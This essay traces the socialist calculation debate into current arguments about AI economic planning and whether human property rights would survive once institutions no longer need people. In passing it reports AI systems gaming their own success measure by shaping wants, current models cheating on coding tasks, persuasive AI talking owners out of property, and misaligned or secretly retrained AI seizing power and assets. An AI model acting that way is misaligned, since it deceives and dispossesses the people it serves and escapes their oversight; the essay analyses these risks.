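### The socialist calculation debate

Mises wrote while Soviet Russia was trying to run an economy largely without money. He accepted that citizens of a socialist state could trade the consumer goods it gave them. If smokers swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, that would be a price, and planners could use it. But the state would own all the mines, railways and machines, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices. Planners considering a railway could list the iron, coal and labour it would use and the transport it would save. Without a common unit, Mises argued, they could not tell whether the transport saved was worth more than the iron, coal and labour used.

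Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, shifted the argument towards knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is never gathered in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and a manager knows which of her machines is idle. Statistics leave such facts out because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. A planner who relied on statistics would therefore have to leave many decisions to the people on the spot, who would need some way to know what everyone else required.

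People can learn from prices that a good has become scarcer without knowing why. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. Its price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less of it, although hardly any of them know what happened. Manski notes that the economists who introduced the Iowa Electronic Markets, an early prediction market, to other researchers cited Hayek in support. But the tin example is quite unlike a poll, because most users of tin have no opinion about the mine for the price to average. They respond to a higher cost, which rose because a few people who knew something bought or sold.

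The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in 1936 that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for each machine and material, and tell the managers of state firms to use the cheapest methods at those prices. It would then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up. Ada and Ben arrived at one can per sack in the same way, and the arithmetic is the same whoever announces the prices.

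One answer is that it matters who owns the goods being traded. Mises considered a scheme in which a state coal syndicate sells to a state iron syndicate, and he insisted that no price could form between them unless each owned what it used in production. Ada gives up her own grain when she buys fuel, but a manager who buys machines with the state's money gives up nothing of her own, so she might ask for too many or gamble on a bad project. The Human Progress article, which opposes AI planning on similar grounds, also cites its writers' own research on former socialist countries, where meaningful prices returned only after governments restored private exchange and budget discipline.

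This is a good objection to a careless version of Lange's scheme, but it does not show that the managers must own the machines. Company managers handle other people's capital too, and the threat of dismissal helps keep them careful. A state could do something similar if it actually dismissed managers and let firms fail. Private exchange and budget discipline returned together after socialism, so the post-socialist evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

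Hayek answered that economic problems arise only because things change, and that a central board could not gather everyone's local knowledge and issue orders in time. Lange's board would have an easier job, because it would only have to watch for shortages and surpluses, but it might still be adjusting the price of tin for one mine closure when another mine closed. This delay would matter less if the board could know more and act faster, and AI might help with both.

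### How AI could shift control to the centre

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines this possibility with a model of a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. No contract can cover everything a good manager does, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If a manager owns her café and its ovens, she can still earn something on her own if she falls out with headquarters, so she has more reason to make the effort. But if headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which may make her effort more productive.

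Let *λ* be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a little more effort from the manager, and let *α* be the fraction of the uncoordinated value that she could obtain alone. The parties divide their earnings according to what each one adds, averaged over the different orders in which they could have joined. Apart from a term that is the same in both cases, her incentive is proportional to *λ*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + *α*/2 if she owns hers. Headquarters always has at least as much incentive when it is the owner. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more if

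*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

For example, if a manager could obtain 20% of the value on her own, central ownership is better whenever coordination raises the value of her effort by more than 60%.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the same model to restate Hayek's argument. Suppose only the manager can use her knowledge of the neighbourhood, and the café is worthless without it. Headquarters could own her ovens but could not coordinate the cafés without her, so taking the ovens would only weaken her incentive. Local ownership always does better in this case. AI changes the result if it can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, for instance by learning from sales records and recorded conversations. The formula above then applies again.

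Headquarters must also be able to process all that data. If there are *N* cafés and it can handle only *K* of them, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and *α* still at 20%, a headquarters that can handle ten of them needs a *λ* above 12, which is hard to imagine. One that can handle all 100 needs a *λ* just above 1.2.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find some early signs of the shift. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. That rise fits the theory, but most of it happened before modern AI, and large chains have other advantages, such as bargaining power over suppliers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay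 local, because AI may handle rare situations badly, signals take time to travel, and laws may require a human to decide. They add that knowledge can also be copied in the other direction, so a local owner could use what only headquarters used to know.

Central control in this model still leaves an owner, since headquarters owns the cafés and loses money if customers stay away. It also buys flour and sells coffee at market prices. Mises noticed that state-run firms in market economies could likewise calculate sensibly because the private firms around them were setting prices. A successful chain of 10,000 cafés is therefore weak evidence that a whole economy could run as a single firm, however much information its computers hold.

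### Prices that a computer could work out

In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) considers an economy in which machines do all production and management. He uses a method for planning production that the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich published in 1939. The method gives every scarce input a shadow price, the amount by which one more unit of that input would raise the planner's objective.

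Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of steel and no other input is scarce. A tonne makes either 20 bicycles, which sell for $100 each, or 10 stoves, which sell for $150 each. The example keeps prices fixed for simplicity, though in reality the price of bicycles would fall as more were made. The planner wants to maximise the total value of what people buy.

| | Value of goods from a tonne | Shadow price of a tonne | Profit |
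|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Stoves | $1,500 | $2,000 | −$500 |

The best plan uses all the steel to make 2,000 bicycles, worth $200,000 in total. Another tonne of steel would add $2,000 to that total, so the shadow price of steel is $2,000 a tonne, even though consumers never buy steel. At this price, making bicycles breaks even and making stoves would lose money. As McAllester presents it, Kantorovich's result is that small changes cannot improve a plan if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. A fully informed planner and a crowd of competing, profit-seeking firms would therefore recognise the same plan as the best.

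This answers part of Mises's argument. He conceded that planners might value a machine by working out what people would lose without it, but he denied that they could express that value as a money price. In the example they can, because losing a tonne of steel means losing bicycles that people would have bought for $2,000. Hayek said that even a single mind with all the facts would need numerical rates for weighing one resource against another. In principle, then, steel can have a useful price even if nobody trades it, provided that somebody buys the bicycles.

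In practice, the planner would have to know what every process uses and produces, knowledge that Hayek thought no one could collect. McAllester also gives a test for an optimum without a full method for reaching one. Consumer prices change as production changes, so the planner would have to measure them again at every step. A plan could also pass the test even though a large change would improve it. Capable AI might overcome much of this, but it would still need to be told which goods are worth more than others.

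### Who decides what the steel is for

In the example, that information came from the prices of $100 and $150. If the people who wanted stoves became richer and a stove sold for $250, a tonne of steel would be worth $2,500 when made into stoves, and the planner would stop making bicycles. The planner could not have worked out which pair of prices to use, however much computing power it had. A ruler could also set the numbers by decree, but then the planner would allocate the steel according to the ruler's priorities.

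McAllester takes the numbers from what human consumers buy, which he compares to voting. He acknowledges that the rich get more votes and that poor people's needs may be more pressing. He sets this problem aside, but suggests that purchases would be a better guide to what people value if everyone had the same basic income. Together with Mises's trade in cigars and cigarettes, this gives a fairly coherent picture of how AI could plan an economy without privately owned machines. Everyone would receive spending money, their purchases would set the prices of bicycles and stoves, and a computer would work out the value of steel. People would still need a secure claim to the spending money, and somebody would have to make sure the computer kept basing its calculations on their purchases.

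The purchases might also stop being independent of the planner. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it has helped to create. If the planner also advised people on what to buy, it could raise its measured success by persuading them to pay twice as much for the same bicycles.

McAllester specifies that the buyers are human, but the mathematics would be the same if they were not. Suppose an AI system with money of its own will pay $3,000 for the server racks that a tonne of steel can make. If the planner counts its purchases, steel is worth $3,000 a tonne and people get no bicycles or stoves until they outbid it. In the betting market, the bridge contract would still trade at 0.75 if Olga were a trading program that held $90 and bet by the same formula. If AI systems came to direct half of all assets,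 as in the earlier example of assets growing at different rates, their bets could affect prices as much as everyone else's combined.

The critics are therefore right that allocating resources takes more than collecting opinions. Someone has to want one thing more than another and have something to give up for it, and decision-makers have to lose something when they choose badly. Mises and Hayek had humans in mind, but their arguments would apply equally to software with limited funds and its own goals. A society of AIs that owned property would have the same reasons to use prices, and people would influence those prices only through what they still owned or received.

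## The case that human property rights weaken when institutions stop needing people

What people own can give them influence over prices only while somebody enforces their claims. The argument that AI would weaken this protection has five steps:

1. Markets serve human owners only if people broadly agree on who owns what and expect those claims to last.
2. Claims last only if someone enforces them.
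3. Those who enforce claims protect ordinary people's property partly because they need those people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and willing subjects.
4. AI could supply most of what they now get from these people.
5. One reason for protecting ordinary people's property would therefore weaken.

The argument depends on how much institutions protect ordinary owners because they need them. If judges and police protect owners mainly because they believe in the law, no longer needing those owners might change little. The argument concerns states, courts, registries or firms that people who hold rights can reward, punish or replace. AI could make these institutions less answerable to those people without anyone changing a law.

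In a February 2026 essay, Jan Kulveit objected to economic models that take property rights as given. He pointed out that enforcing the records behind most titles ultimately takes a state that has a monopoly on violence, can monitor what people do, and is willing to act as an independent enforcer. Communist, colonial and despotic governments have shown that private property depends on power even when everyone involved is human. Kulveit therefore argued that assuming stable property rights means assuming something about who will govern.

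He also warned that each such assumption makes a forecast less likely to apply. If a forecast depends on ten of them, and each has a 60% chance of being right, it applies in only 0.6% of cases. This calculation assumes they are independent, which they probably aren't, since a country whose courts keep working will probably have working tax offices too. One reader replied that economists need only state that they assume surviving institutions and well-aligned AI (AI that does what people intend). Kulveit answered that in a debate about who gets what, it also matters whose intentions the AI follows.

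### What AI could replace

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People generate taxes and profits, and they can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening revolt. If AI generated the money instead, states and companies would have less reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. In their example, parents might still want human teachers, but the state would no longer gain anything by paying for schools.

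Rudolf Laine developed part of this argument in an earlier essay on what capital would be worth once AI replaced labour. He gave three reasons why states sometimes treat people well: moral ideas that spread after the Enlightenment, wealth and technology that make helping people affordable, and competition between states. He thought people underrate the effect of competition. Since the Industrial Revolution, a state that wanted to be strong has needed skilled workers and efficient markets, whereas a feudal ruler did best by taking everything peasants could survive without. Laine expected that once AI could do the work, people would become irrelevant to the state rather than a resource for it to exploit.

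People who do essential work have leverage because they can stop doing it. If the engineers who run a country's power stations went on strike, the government would have to negotiate quickly, so it would hesitate to take their houses. If AI ran the power stations, the engineers would lose that leverage. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that owners of capital, skilled people and labourers have depended on one another throughout history, and that capable AI and robots would end this. Elites would then have reasons to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. He describes this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would be disastrous.

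Governments also need people's taxes. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models how automation can strain public budgets because governments tax labour at higher rates than capital. If the rates were 30% on wages and 15% on income from capital, tax revenue in the earlier economy of 100 units would fall from 24 to 15.75 when automation cut wages from 60 to 5. Output would have to grow by about half to restore the lost revenue at the same rates. The share of revenue that came from wages would also fall from three quarters to about a tenth, so the government would depend mostly on whoever owned the machines.

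*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. It warns that a state funded by taxes on AI will lose its incentive to look after citizens, and likens it to states dependent on oil. It therefore argues that governments should pass the tax before that incentive disappears. But revenue from AI, including from this tax, would free a government from needing its citizens. The tax could support people who have no wages, but it would not give the government a reason to keep supporting them.

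Seizing property takes people who are willing to do it. Soldiers may refuse to evict their neighbours, or may side with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build an army and police force of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty and suppress uprisings, and that insiders, hackers or foreign enemies might take over such a force. The dictator would still depend heavily on loyal engineers, even though he would need fewer loyal soldiers.

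A government that wanted to take a million homes would need clerks to change the register, judges to approve the orders and bailiffs to carry them out. Any of them could refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If AI did these jobs, a single instruction might be enough. Automating the registry could protect owners from bribed clerks and forged transfers, but it could also leave them more exposed to whoever runs the registry.

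Consent is harder to replace because the law gives votes only to people, but a government might still need less of it. Drago and Laine expect AI to help states detect nearly every serious threat to their power, and suggest that cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. An elected government would still have to win elections, but it would have less to fear from voters between them.

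### When protecting property pays

A ruler who cares only about wealth would compare the gains from taking a group's property with the costs. Let *V* be the value of what the ruler could seize, *C* the value of the cooperation that would be lost, and *R* the cost of overcoming resistance. Protecting the group pays while

*C* + *R* > *V*.

Suppose ordinary households own homes and savings worth 200 units and pay 30 units a year in tax. If the ruler seized their property, many would emigrate, hide income or stop working, and tax payments would fall to 15. If the ruler discounts future income at 5% a year, losing 15 units every year is equivalent to losing 15/0.05 = 300 today. Strikes, riots and mutinies would cost another 60, so the ruler would lose 360 units to gain 200. Now suppose that after automation the households pay only 2 units a year in tax, of which the ruler would lose half, and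 robots reduce the cost of resistance to 10. The ruler would then lose only 1/0.05 + 10 = 30 units to gain the same 200.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax lost each year | 15 | 1 |
| Value today of that loss (*C*) | 300 | 20 |
| Cost of resistance (*R*) | 60 | 10 |
| Total cost of seizure | 360 | 30 |
| Value of property (*V*) | 200 | 200 |
| What pays | Protecting | Seizing |

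These numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. If the households could resist in ways that cost the ruler more than 180, the ruler would still leave them alone after automation. A ruler who expected to lose power soon would care less about future taxes. At a discount rate of 20%, losing 15 units a year is only as bad as losing 75 today, so seizure would cost 135 and would be profitable even before automation. Being useful to a ruler therefore protects people only if the ruler plans ahead.

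The ruler could also leave people's property alone but stop protecting it from others. Suppose courts and police cost 4 units a year, and tax revenue would fall by 15 units without them. A selfish ruler would pay for them. If they preserved only 1 unit of revenue a year after automation, the ruler would close them unless AI could do their work for less than that. It might, since automation could also make protecting people cheaper.

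*Automation and Repression* models a state that represents the owners of capital. In the model, automation raises capital's share of national income, which makes a successful workers' revolt more likely. The state can respond by limiting automation, redistributing income to workers or repressing political action. Redistribution and repression both allow more automation, and the state prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital. More capital leads to more automation, which leads to more repression. A state can therefore spend some of the proceeds of automation on reducing the damage that resistance can do. But the model assumes the state already serves capital owners, so it doesn't explain how a democracy would come to do so.

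### How people could lose influence without a hostile ruler

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people step by step. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if nobody planned it and no AI system sought power. Companies would replace workers to save money and governments would replace officials to work faster, and each decision might make sense to the people making it.

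"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate choices, such as what to buy, whom to vote for and which laws to demand. Implicit alignment comes from institutions' need for people. For example, a government that needs healthy soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to fund hospitals even if no voter asks for them. Replacing people with AI removes this reason. Explicit alignment might weaken too, since people without wages have less to spend, and politicians may come to rely on AI to draft and even interpret laws.

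The losses could reinforce each other. If AI companies earned most of the income, they could pay for more lobbying, and the resulting laws could help them earn more. Kulveit and his co-authors don't think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would be enough to prevent this.

The paper also distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, although they may live better than before. This happened in the earlier example, where AI systems came to direct half of all assets while human owners became four times as rich. Absolute disempowerment means that people lose the ability to secure what they need, which the paper warns could end in human extinction.

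A falling share can still lead to an absolute loss. If two groups compete to influence a tax law, the outcome partly depends on how much each can spend compared with the other. Human owners who had become four times as rich might lose a contest they would have won before, and then have to pay the tax. A smaller share also buys less of anything in fixed supply, as Song's tenant found with land.

One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical claims. The complaint is reasonable, because "disempowerment" could mean that a property owner has their assets openly seized, sees their share slowly diluted, or keeps legal title but loses control.

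### Seizure, dilution and empty title

Expropriation means taking an owner's property without consent or adequate payment, by force, law or tax. Its most obvious form is open seizure, which AI systems might carry out themselves. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a future in which a human economy and an AI economy compete for land, energy and minerals. It warns that sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights, capture all physical capital, and set human incomes at any level, possibly zero. Its analysis of taxes and benefits assumes this doesn't happen, because no human redistribution policy would matter if it did.

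Slow dilution through taxes and rule changes might provoke much less resistance than open seizure, because it is harder to notice. Suppose people without wages owed an annual tax of 2% of the value of the share of their home they still owned, and could pay it only by giving up part of that share. After about 34 years, they would own half the home. Shareholders could suffer a similar loss if companies could issue new shares to insiders for nothing. If the number of shares grew by 5% a year, an existing holder's stake would halve in about 14 years.

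A ruler who could not risk seizing 200 units from the households in the table might easily take 4 units a year through a wealth tax. Every court could enforce the tax, and every registry could record the transfers correctly. But if the tax paid for an income for everyone, most people might gain from it. Whether it dispossesses people depends on where the money goes and whether those who pay can still change the rules.

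An owner can also keep legal title but lose control, as in the earlier case of the fund run by software. Kulveit gives an example in which humans lose the title too. A philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge because he considers them more reliable than people. The foundation keeps its patents, reinvests everything it earns, and continues to follow his original instructions even if he changes his mind. No person receives its income. Kulveit argues that if many people did this, humans could end up owning almost no capital, even if nobody stole anything and no AI system disobeyed its instructions.

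*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the 2025 paper, questions why competition would push people to give up ownership. An investor could let AI systems manage all her money without supervision, keep the profits, and compete just as well as someone who had given the money away. This argument holds if the AI stays loyal and she can take money out whenever she wants. She would then lose little by giving up day-to-day decisions, and might even become richer. But if she can never sell, spend or redirect anything, her legal ownership makes little practical difference.

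### What might protect people who are no longer needed

Owners of capital could restrain a government that workers no longer could, much as wealthy lenders are often credited with restraining the English crown after 1688. Suppose that seizing homes would frighten investors into moving their machines abroad, costing the ruler 10 units of tax a year. At a 5% discount rate, that loss has a present value of 200, so the cost of seizure after automation would be 230 instead of 30. The households would be safe again, even though the ruler no longer needed them. A ruler who taxes the whole economy has a reason not to frighten investors because they have an encompassing interest in its output.

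This protection depends on investors fearing that their own property will be next. They might not worry about a law that applied only to small homes, and a company that wanted land for data centres might support it. Carvalho expects the leading AI companies to gain power like that of a national strike, because they could cut off a country's access to essential systems. They could use that power to defend everyone's property or only their own. He also expects them to become partners of the security services, which might leave them little interest in restraining the government.

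Laine's argument relies on some of this protection. He expected that when AI replaced labour, people who already had a lot of capital would gain a permanent advantage over everyone else. That would require someone to keep enforcing their property rights. His argument therefore mainly shows why people who live by working would lose leverage, not that property in general would become insecure.

Votes and constitutional rights do not depend on how productive a person is. A retired cleaner has as many votes as a surgeon, and courts protect the savings of people who will never work or fight again. Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, model how the level of automation would differ under different voting systems. If wealth is more concentrated than labour, one person, one vote leads to less automation than would maximise output, because the typical voter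 has more to lose in wages than to gain from capital. One dollar, one vote may lead to too much. When they fit the model to American data, the labour share depends heavily on the voting system.

Their result suggests that voters could slow the process that makes them less useful. But votes work only if officials count them and soldiers do not overturn the election, and AI might replace both. Laine considered democracy the best protection available, but noted that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

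Officials might also protect people because they think it is right. This could become very cheap, so a rich state would not need to be very generous to let people keep their homes. Laine calculated that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled 16 times, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

The usual reply is that even modestly generous institutions would lose out to their competitors. Suppose a state that supports its people grows by 18% a year, while a ruthless rival that starts out the same size grows by 20%. The rival's economy would be 18% larger after ten years and twice as large after about 41. The generous state might still survive for decades, particularly if it had allies or nuclear weapons. But in a closely matched war, even a small difference could be decisive much sooner.

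AI systems could also enforce the law more faithfully than people do. Robot police that refused illegal orders could protect households better than soldiers who feared punishment for disobeying, and seizing property might then be far harder than it is today. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests, which might help them notice a harmful tax before a legislature approves it.

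Designing the police this way would prevent illegal seizure, but not a lawfully passed tax. It would also work only while nobody could secretly retrain them. In a human police force, each officer might refuse an order, but if AI officers all run the same software, someone might need to corrupt only one design to control the whole force.

### Whether people would lose power in other ways first

Some critics think the argument focuses on the wrong danger. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader argued that economic incentives act weakly and slowly. If people lost control for a reason other than misaligned AI, the reader expected the cause to be an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying. A co-author replied that incentives act faster when everything else changes faster, and often take effect suddenly in a crisis, as when the world wars transformed governments within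 a few years. The co-author added that leaders who see where competition is heading may act before it forces them to. The reader answered that speed, crises and planning would help coups and propaganda just as much.

The reader may well be right about which would happen first, but the author also pointed out that coups and lobbying become easier as people lose their economic role. A general who seizes power today has to find pilots, tax collectors and power-station engineers among people who may hate him. It would be easier if AI could do those jobs. The order matters more when choosing precautions, since checking military software for backdoors would not keep a government dependent on its taxpayers.

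Another reader thought the series assumed that AI would become able to do every job but stop improving before it became dangerous. The reader argued that an economy that can run without people can also make weapons without them. An author denied assuming that progress would stop, and agreed that AI that could automate everything would be dangerous. If such AI escaped human control, people would probably face open seizure of their property before slow dilution had much effect.

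The most detailed criticism is in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. It accepts that states may stop serving citizens whose labour they don't need, and that power may concentrate among a few capital owners, executives and officials. But it argues that these few would probably keep their power. If AI did what they wanted, they could ask truthful assistants where competition was leading and then agree to limit it. Perhaps dozens of people would have to cooperate, because there are only a few leading countries and AI companies. It estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

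David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, concedes that AI systems aligned to a person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for them. The paper still argues that people could lose influence even if each had a fully aligned AI representative. Representatives that each serve one client well may still fail to reach an agreement that would benefit all of them.

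The critical notes then give a hypothetical example of how this could happen. About 20 developers lead the AI industry, and hundreds of other companies adapt their systems for sale. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and helps them beat their rivals, even if it uses more than 99% of the resources it controls for its own purposes, and they dismiss warnings as attacks on their way of life. The notes conclude that this story is more convincing than expected, but still less worrying than a coup or power-seeking AI. The disagreement matters less for an ordinary homeowner, because she could lose her home whether or not a few executives kept their power.

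Another argument in the notes is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People could study it as it developed, use AI to help solve it, and act with more urgency as their losses grew. Laine wanted people to secure protections earlier, while governments still needed them. Waiting could be risky for the households in the table. If the cost of seizing their property fell steadily from 360 to 30 over 20 years, it would drop below the property's value after about ten. Until then, a selfish ruler would keep protecting the households, and they might see no sign that anything had changed.

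## The case that human owners would keep their claims

Even a ruler who no longer needed people might leave their property alone. One reason is inertia, which depends on AI systems following the law. If they did, and companies and officials kept profiting from it, today's titles would carry over because nobody with the power to cancel them would want to. The other reason is self-interest, since a party strong enough to take everything might still get more by trading with people or taxing them. This could apply even to an AI that cares nothing about people or their laws.

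### Ownership that carries over

Some people who expect owners to keep their claims predict that shareholders in AI companies will exchange their shares for moons and galaxies. AI Futures Project offers its detailed scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical essay from July 2026, the scenario ends with wealth from before advanced AI becoming permanent property rights in space, and some people buying up other people's galaxies.

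In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen attacked such predictions in an essay on LessWrong. Like Kulveit, he argued that property rights depend on whoever has the power to enforce them, and he expected a superintelligence to be stronger than any current enforcer. He gave the example of a chief executive who has made an AI loyal to himself. Lermen argued that this executive would be unlikely to step down just because the board had the legal right to dismiss him, and that an AI loyal to nobody would have even less reason to respect the board's legal authority.

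Lermen also describes two ways owners could lose their property without force. An AI that kept to the letter of the law could still talk people into signing away everything they owned, because they would be hopeless at bargaining with it. Today's owners might also lose their property to an AI that really cared about people, because it would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

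Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote the earlier AI Futures scenario *AI 2027*, replied in the comments. He agreed that property might not survive, and that people would get nothing if the AI were misaligned. But he thought there was a case between a misaligned AI and a saintly one. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and a future AI might follow such a document in the spirit the company intended. Alexander expected the document to contain instructions like those for a good remote worker: serve users well, obey national law, and defer to a board that can change the instructions in certain circumstances. He doubted that companies would have time to change approach between building AI that works like a remote employee and building superintelligence.

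Money could then stay valuable for ordinary political reasons. The people who run AI companies and governments are mostly rich, so they benefit from the present order. Overthrowing that order as advanced AI arrives would be difficult for the same reasons it usually is.

Alexander also explained why he thought Lermen's chief executive would fail. To make the AI serve him personally, the executive would have to say so in a public document or train the AI on a secret one. If he chose the secret document, he would have to replace the staff who train the models with people both corrupt and very competent, retrain every important model over several months, and hope that nobody told the government. His company would also need a lead so large that all its rivals combined could not stop him.

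Other readers thought the plot would be easier than this suggests. The executive might control the signature that makes a specification official and swap the document at the last moment. He would have to buy off some colleagues, but far fewer people than there are property owners. One reader asked whether a whole company might turn its AI against everyone else, which would remove the need to deceive the staff. This objection is better because a company or government acting together might not face most of Alexander's obstacles, which would stop one man acting alone.

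They also disagreed about whether AI would follow the document. A critic pointed out that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests they haven't absorbed their instructions. Someone answered that developers accidentally reward cheating on those tasks during training, so the models may have learned an exception rather than a general disregard for the rules. Lermen replied that a document written for chatbots gives little guidance on what a superintelligence should do, and that a model could understand its instructions perfectly without wanting to follow them.

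Even if everything went as Alexander described, ownership might come to mean less. One reader objected that in *AI 2027* a small oversight committee ends up in charge rather than the shareholders. Alexander answered that such a committee would need the help of much of the existing system, and might keep money in use for that reason. In the passage he quoted, people with the right AI investments become billionaires or trillionaires but remain below the tiny circle that controls the AIs. These investors would still own their assets and receive income from them, but only as long as the committee allowed it.

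Another reader suggested that a board that controlled an obedient superintelligence might divide the gains according to shareholdings. Directors have legal duties to shareholders, and everyone already knows who holds how many shares, so dividing by shareholding is a natural focal point (a rule that parties converge on because each expects the others to follow it). The reader put the chance of such a division at only 1 or 2%. A critic thought people conspiring to take over the world would more naturally split it equally among themselves.

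Alexander doesn't seem to think that a world of rich owners and poor non-owners is likely either. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he compares such outcomes to a "tiny shoreline" between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of plenty. His reply to Lermen therefore shows how property could survive but gives little reason to expect that it will.

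Continuity would also protect claims without ensuring that their original holders keep them. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* cites Russia after the Soviet collapse, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few people within a decade. Lermen's persuasive AI could bring about a similar transfer through a lawful market.

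People who expect property to survive make different assumptions about the speed of change. In Alexander's version of the argument, the old rules survive partly because nobody has time to replace them. Others assume that change will be slow enough for humans to enhance their own abilities and keep up with AI. A fast transition would leave less time to rewrite the law, but it would also leave courts and boards less time to notice that somebody was evading it.

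### A law shared with the machines

The economist Robin Hanson proposed relying on law instead of a company's instructions. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he recalled that when he asked his students what kind of robots they would want, most chose weak, stupid ones without values of their own. Most experts at a workshop he attended were happy for robots to be powerful as long as they had the right values. Hanson thought both groups overlooked what mattered.

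Hanson asked where you would go if you had to leave your country. You would probably look for a place with cheap goods, useful work for someone with your skills, and little robbery, and you wouldn't study surveys of the inhabitants' values. If you were retiring, you would care less about work but just as much about robbery. Hanson applied this to two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, both sides can gain from working together, and they need a law that both accept to settle disputes. Later, when people have few useful skills to offer, they will be like pensioners in a foreign country, living on what they own.

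Hanson's argument starts from the assumption that human owners produce almost nothing. He says it holds only if robots keep the peace with people under the same law that they use among themselves. He thought that people's "retirement income" would then buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

A LessWrong discussion about AI and property raised some doubts about the comparison with pensioners. Young people could vote to kill everyone who has retired and share out their savings. They don't, one commenter suggested, because they expect to retire themselves, because they love their parents, and because it would be hard to organise against the power that old people have accumulated. Only the last reason would apply to AI systems that are indifferent to humans, and very capable ones might soon overcome that power. They might not have to break the law, since they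 could vote for taxes on land or matter so high that people could not afford to exist.

The reply was that AI systems that robbed humans could later be robbed by other AI systems. Guive Assadi bases his case for letting AI systems own property on this idea in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Lermen had already questioned whether AI systems would see robbing humans as a precedent. They might respect one another's property, as countries respect one another's borders, without including people in the agreement. He compared this to how people decide who owns a tree without consulting the dogs that mark it.

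Whether people would keep their property therefore depends largely on how easily AI systems could separate human claims from their own. Suppose an AI lender has a mortgage of 80 on a person's house worth 100. A law that cancelled human titles would cost the lender 80, so it would have reason to oppose the law. But if the law gave the house to the lender, the lender would gain 20. Shared debts and contracts make it more complicated to take people's property, though AI systems might be good at drafting exceptions that protect their own claims.

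Another commenter argued that respect for property does not need human institutions, citing the biologist John Maynard Smith's work on animals that compete for territory. Suppose an animal gains 10 points from winning a territory and loses 30 from losing a fight. Two equally strong animals that always fight will average (10 − 30)/2 = −10 each. Animals that defend what they reached first, and give way to others who were there first, will average 5, because each is first half the time and they never fight. An aggressor among them would gain 10 when it arrived first but lose 10 on average when it attacked an owner, so it would average 0 and do worse than the animals that respect ownership, even without police.

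The result changes if the aggressor wins 99% of its fights. Attacking an owner is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = 9.6, and the aggressor averages 9.8. The same convention could prevent fights among AI systems of similar strength and still leave people owning nothing.

### When the stronger party gains by holding back

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would restrain an AI that can win every fight. He grants most of the pessimists' assumptions, including that the AI places no value on human welfare and wants to acquire resources. For example, it might want to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson works through four cases, removing people's advantages one by one.

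In the first case, a government can still punish the AI. The AI decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to do nothing or to take the zinc back and punish it, perhaps with a fine or a limit on its electricity. The AI does best from unpunished theft (*S*), less well from trade (*E*), and worst if it steals and people punish it (−*P*), so *S* > *E* > −*P*. People prefer trade to either kind of theft. These invented numbers fit that ordering:

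| What happens | Payoff to the AI | Payoff to people |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | 6 | 5 |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | 10 | −10 |
| The AI steals and people punish it | −8 | −4 |

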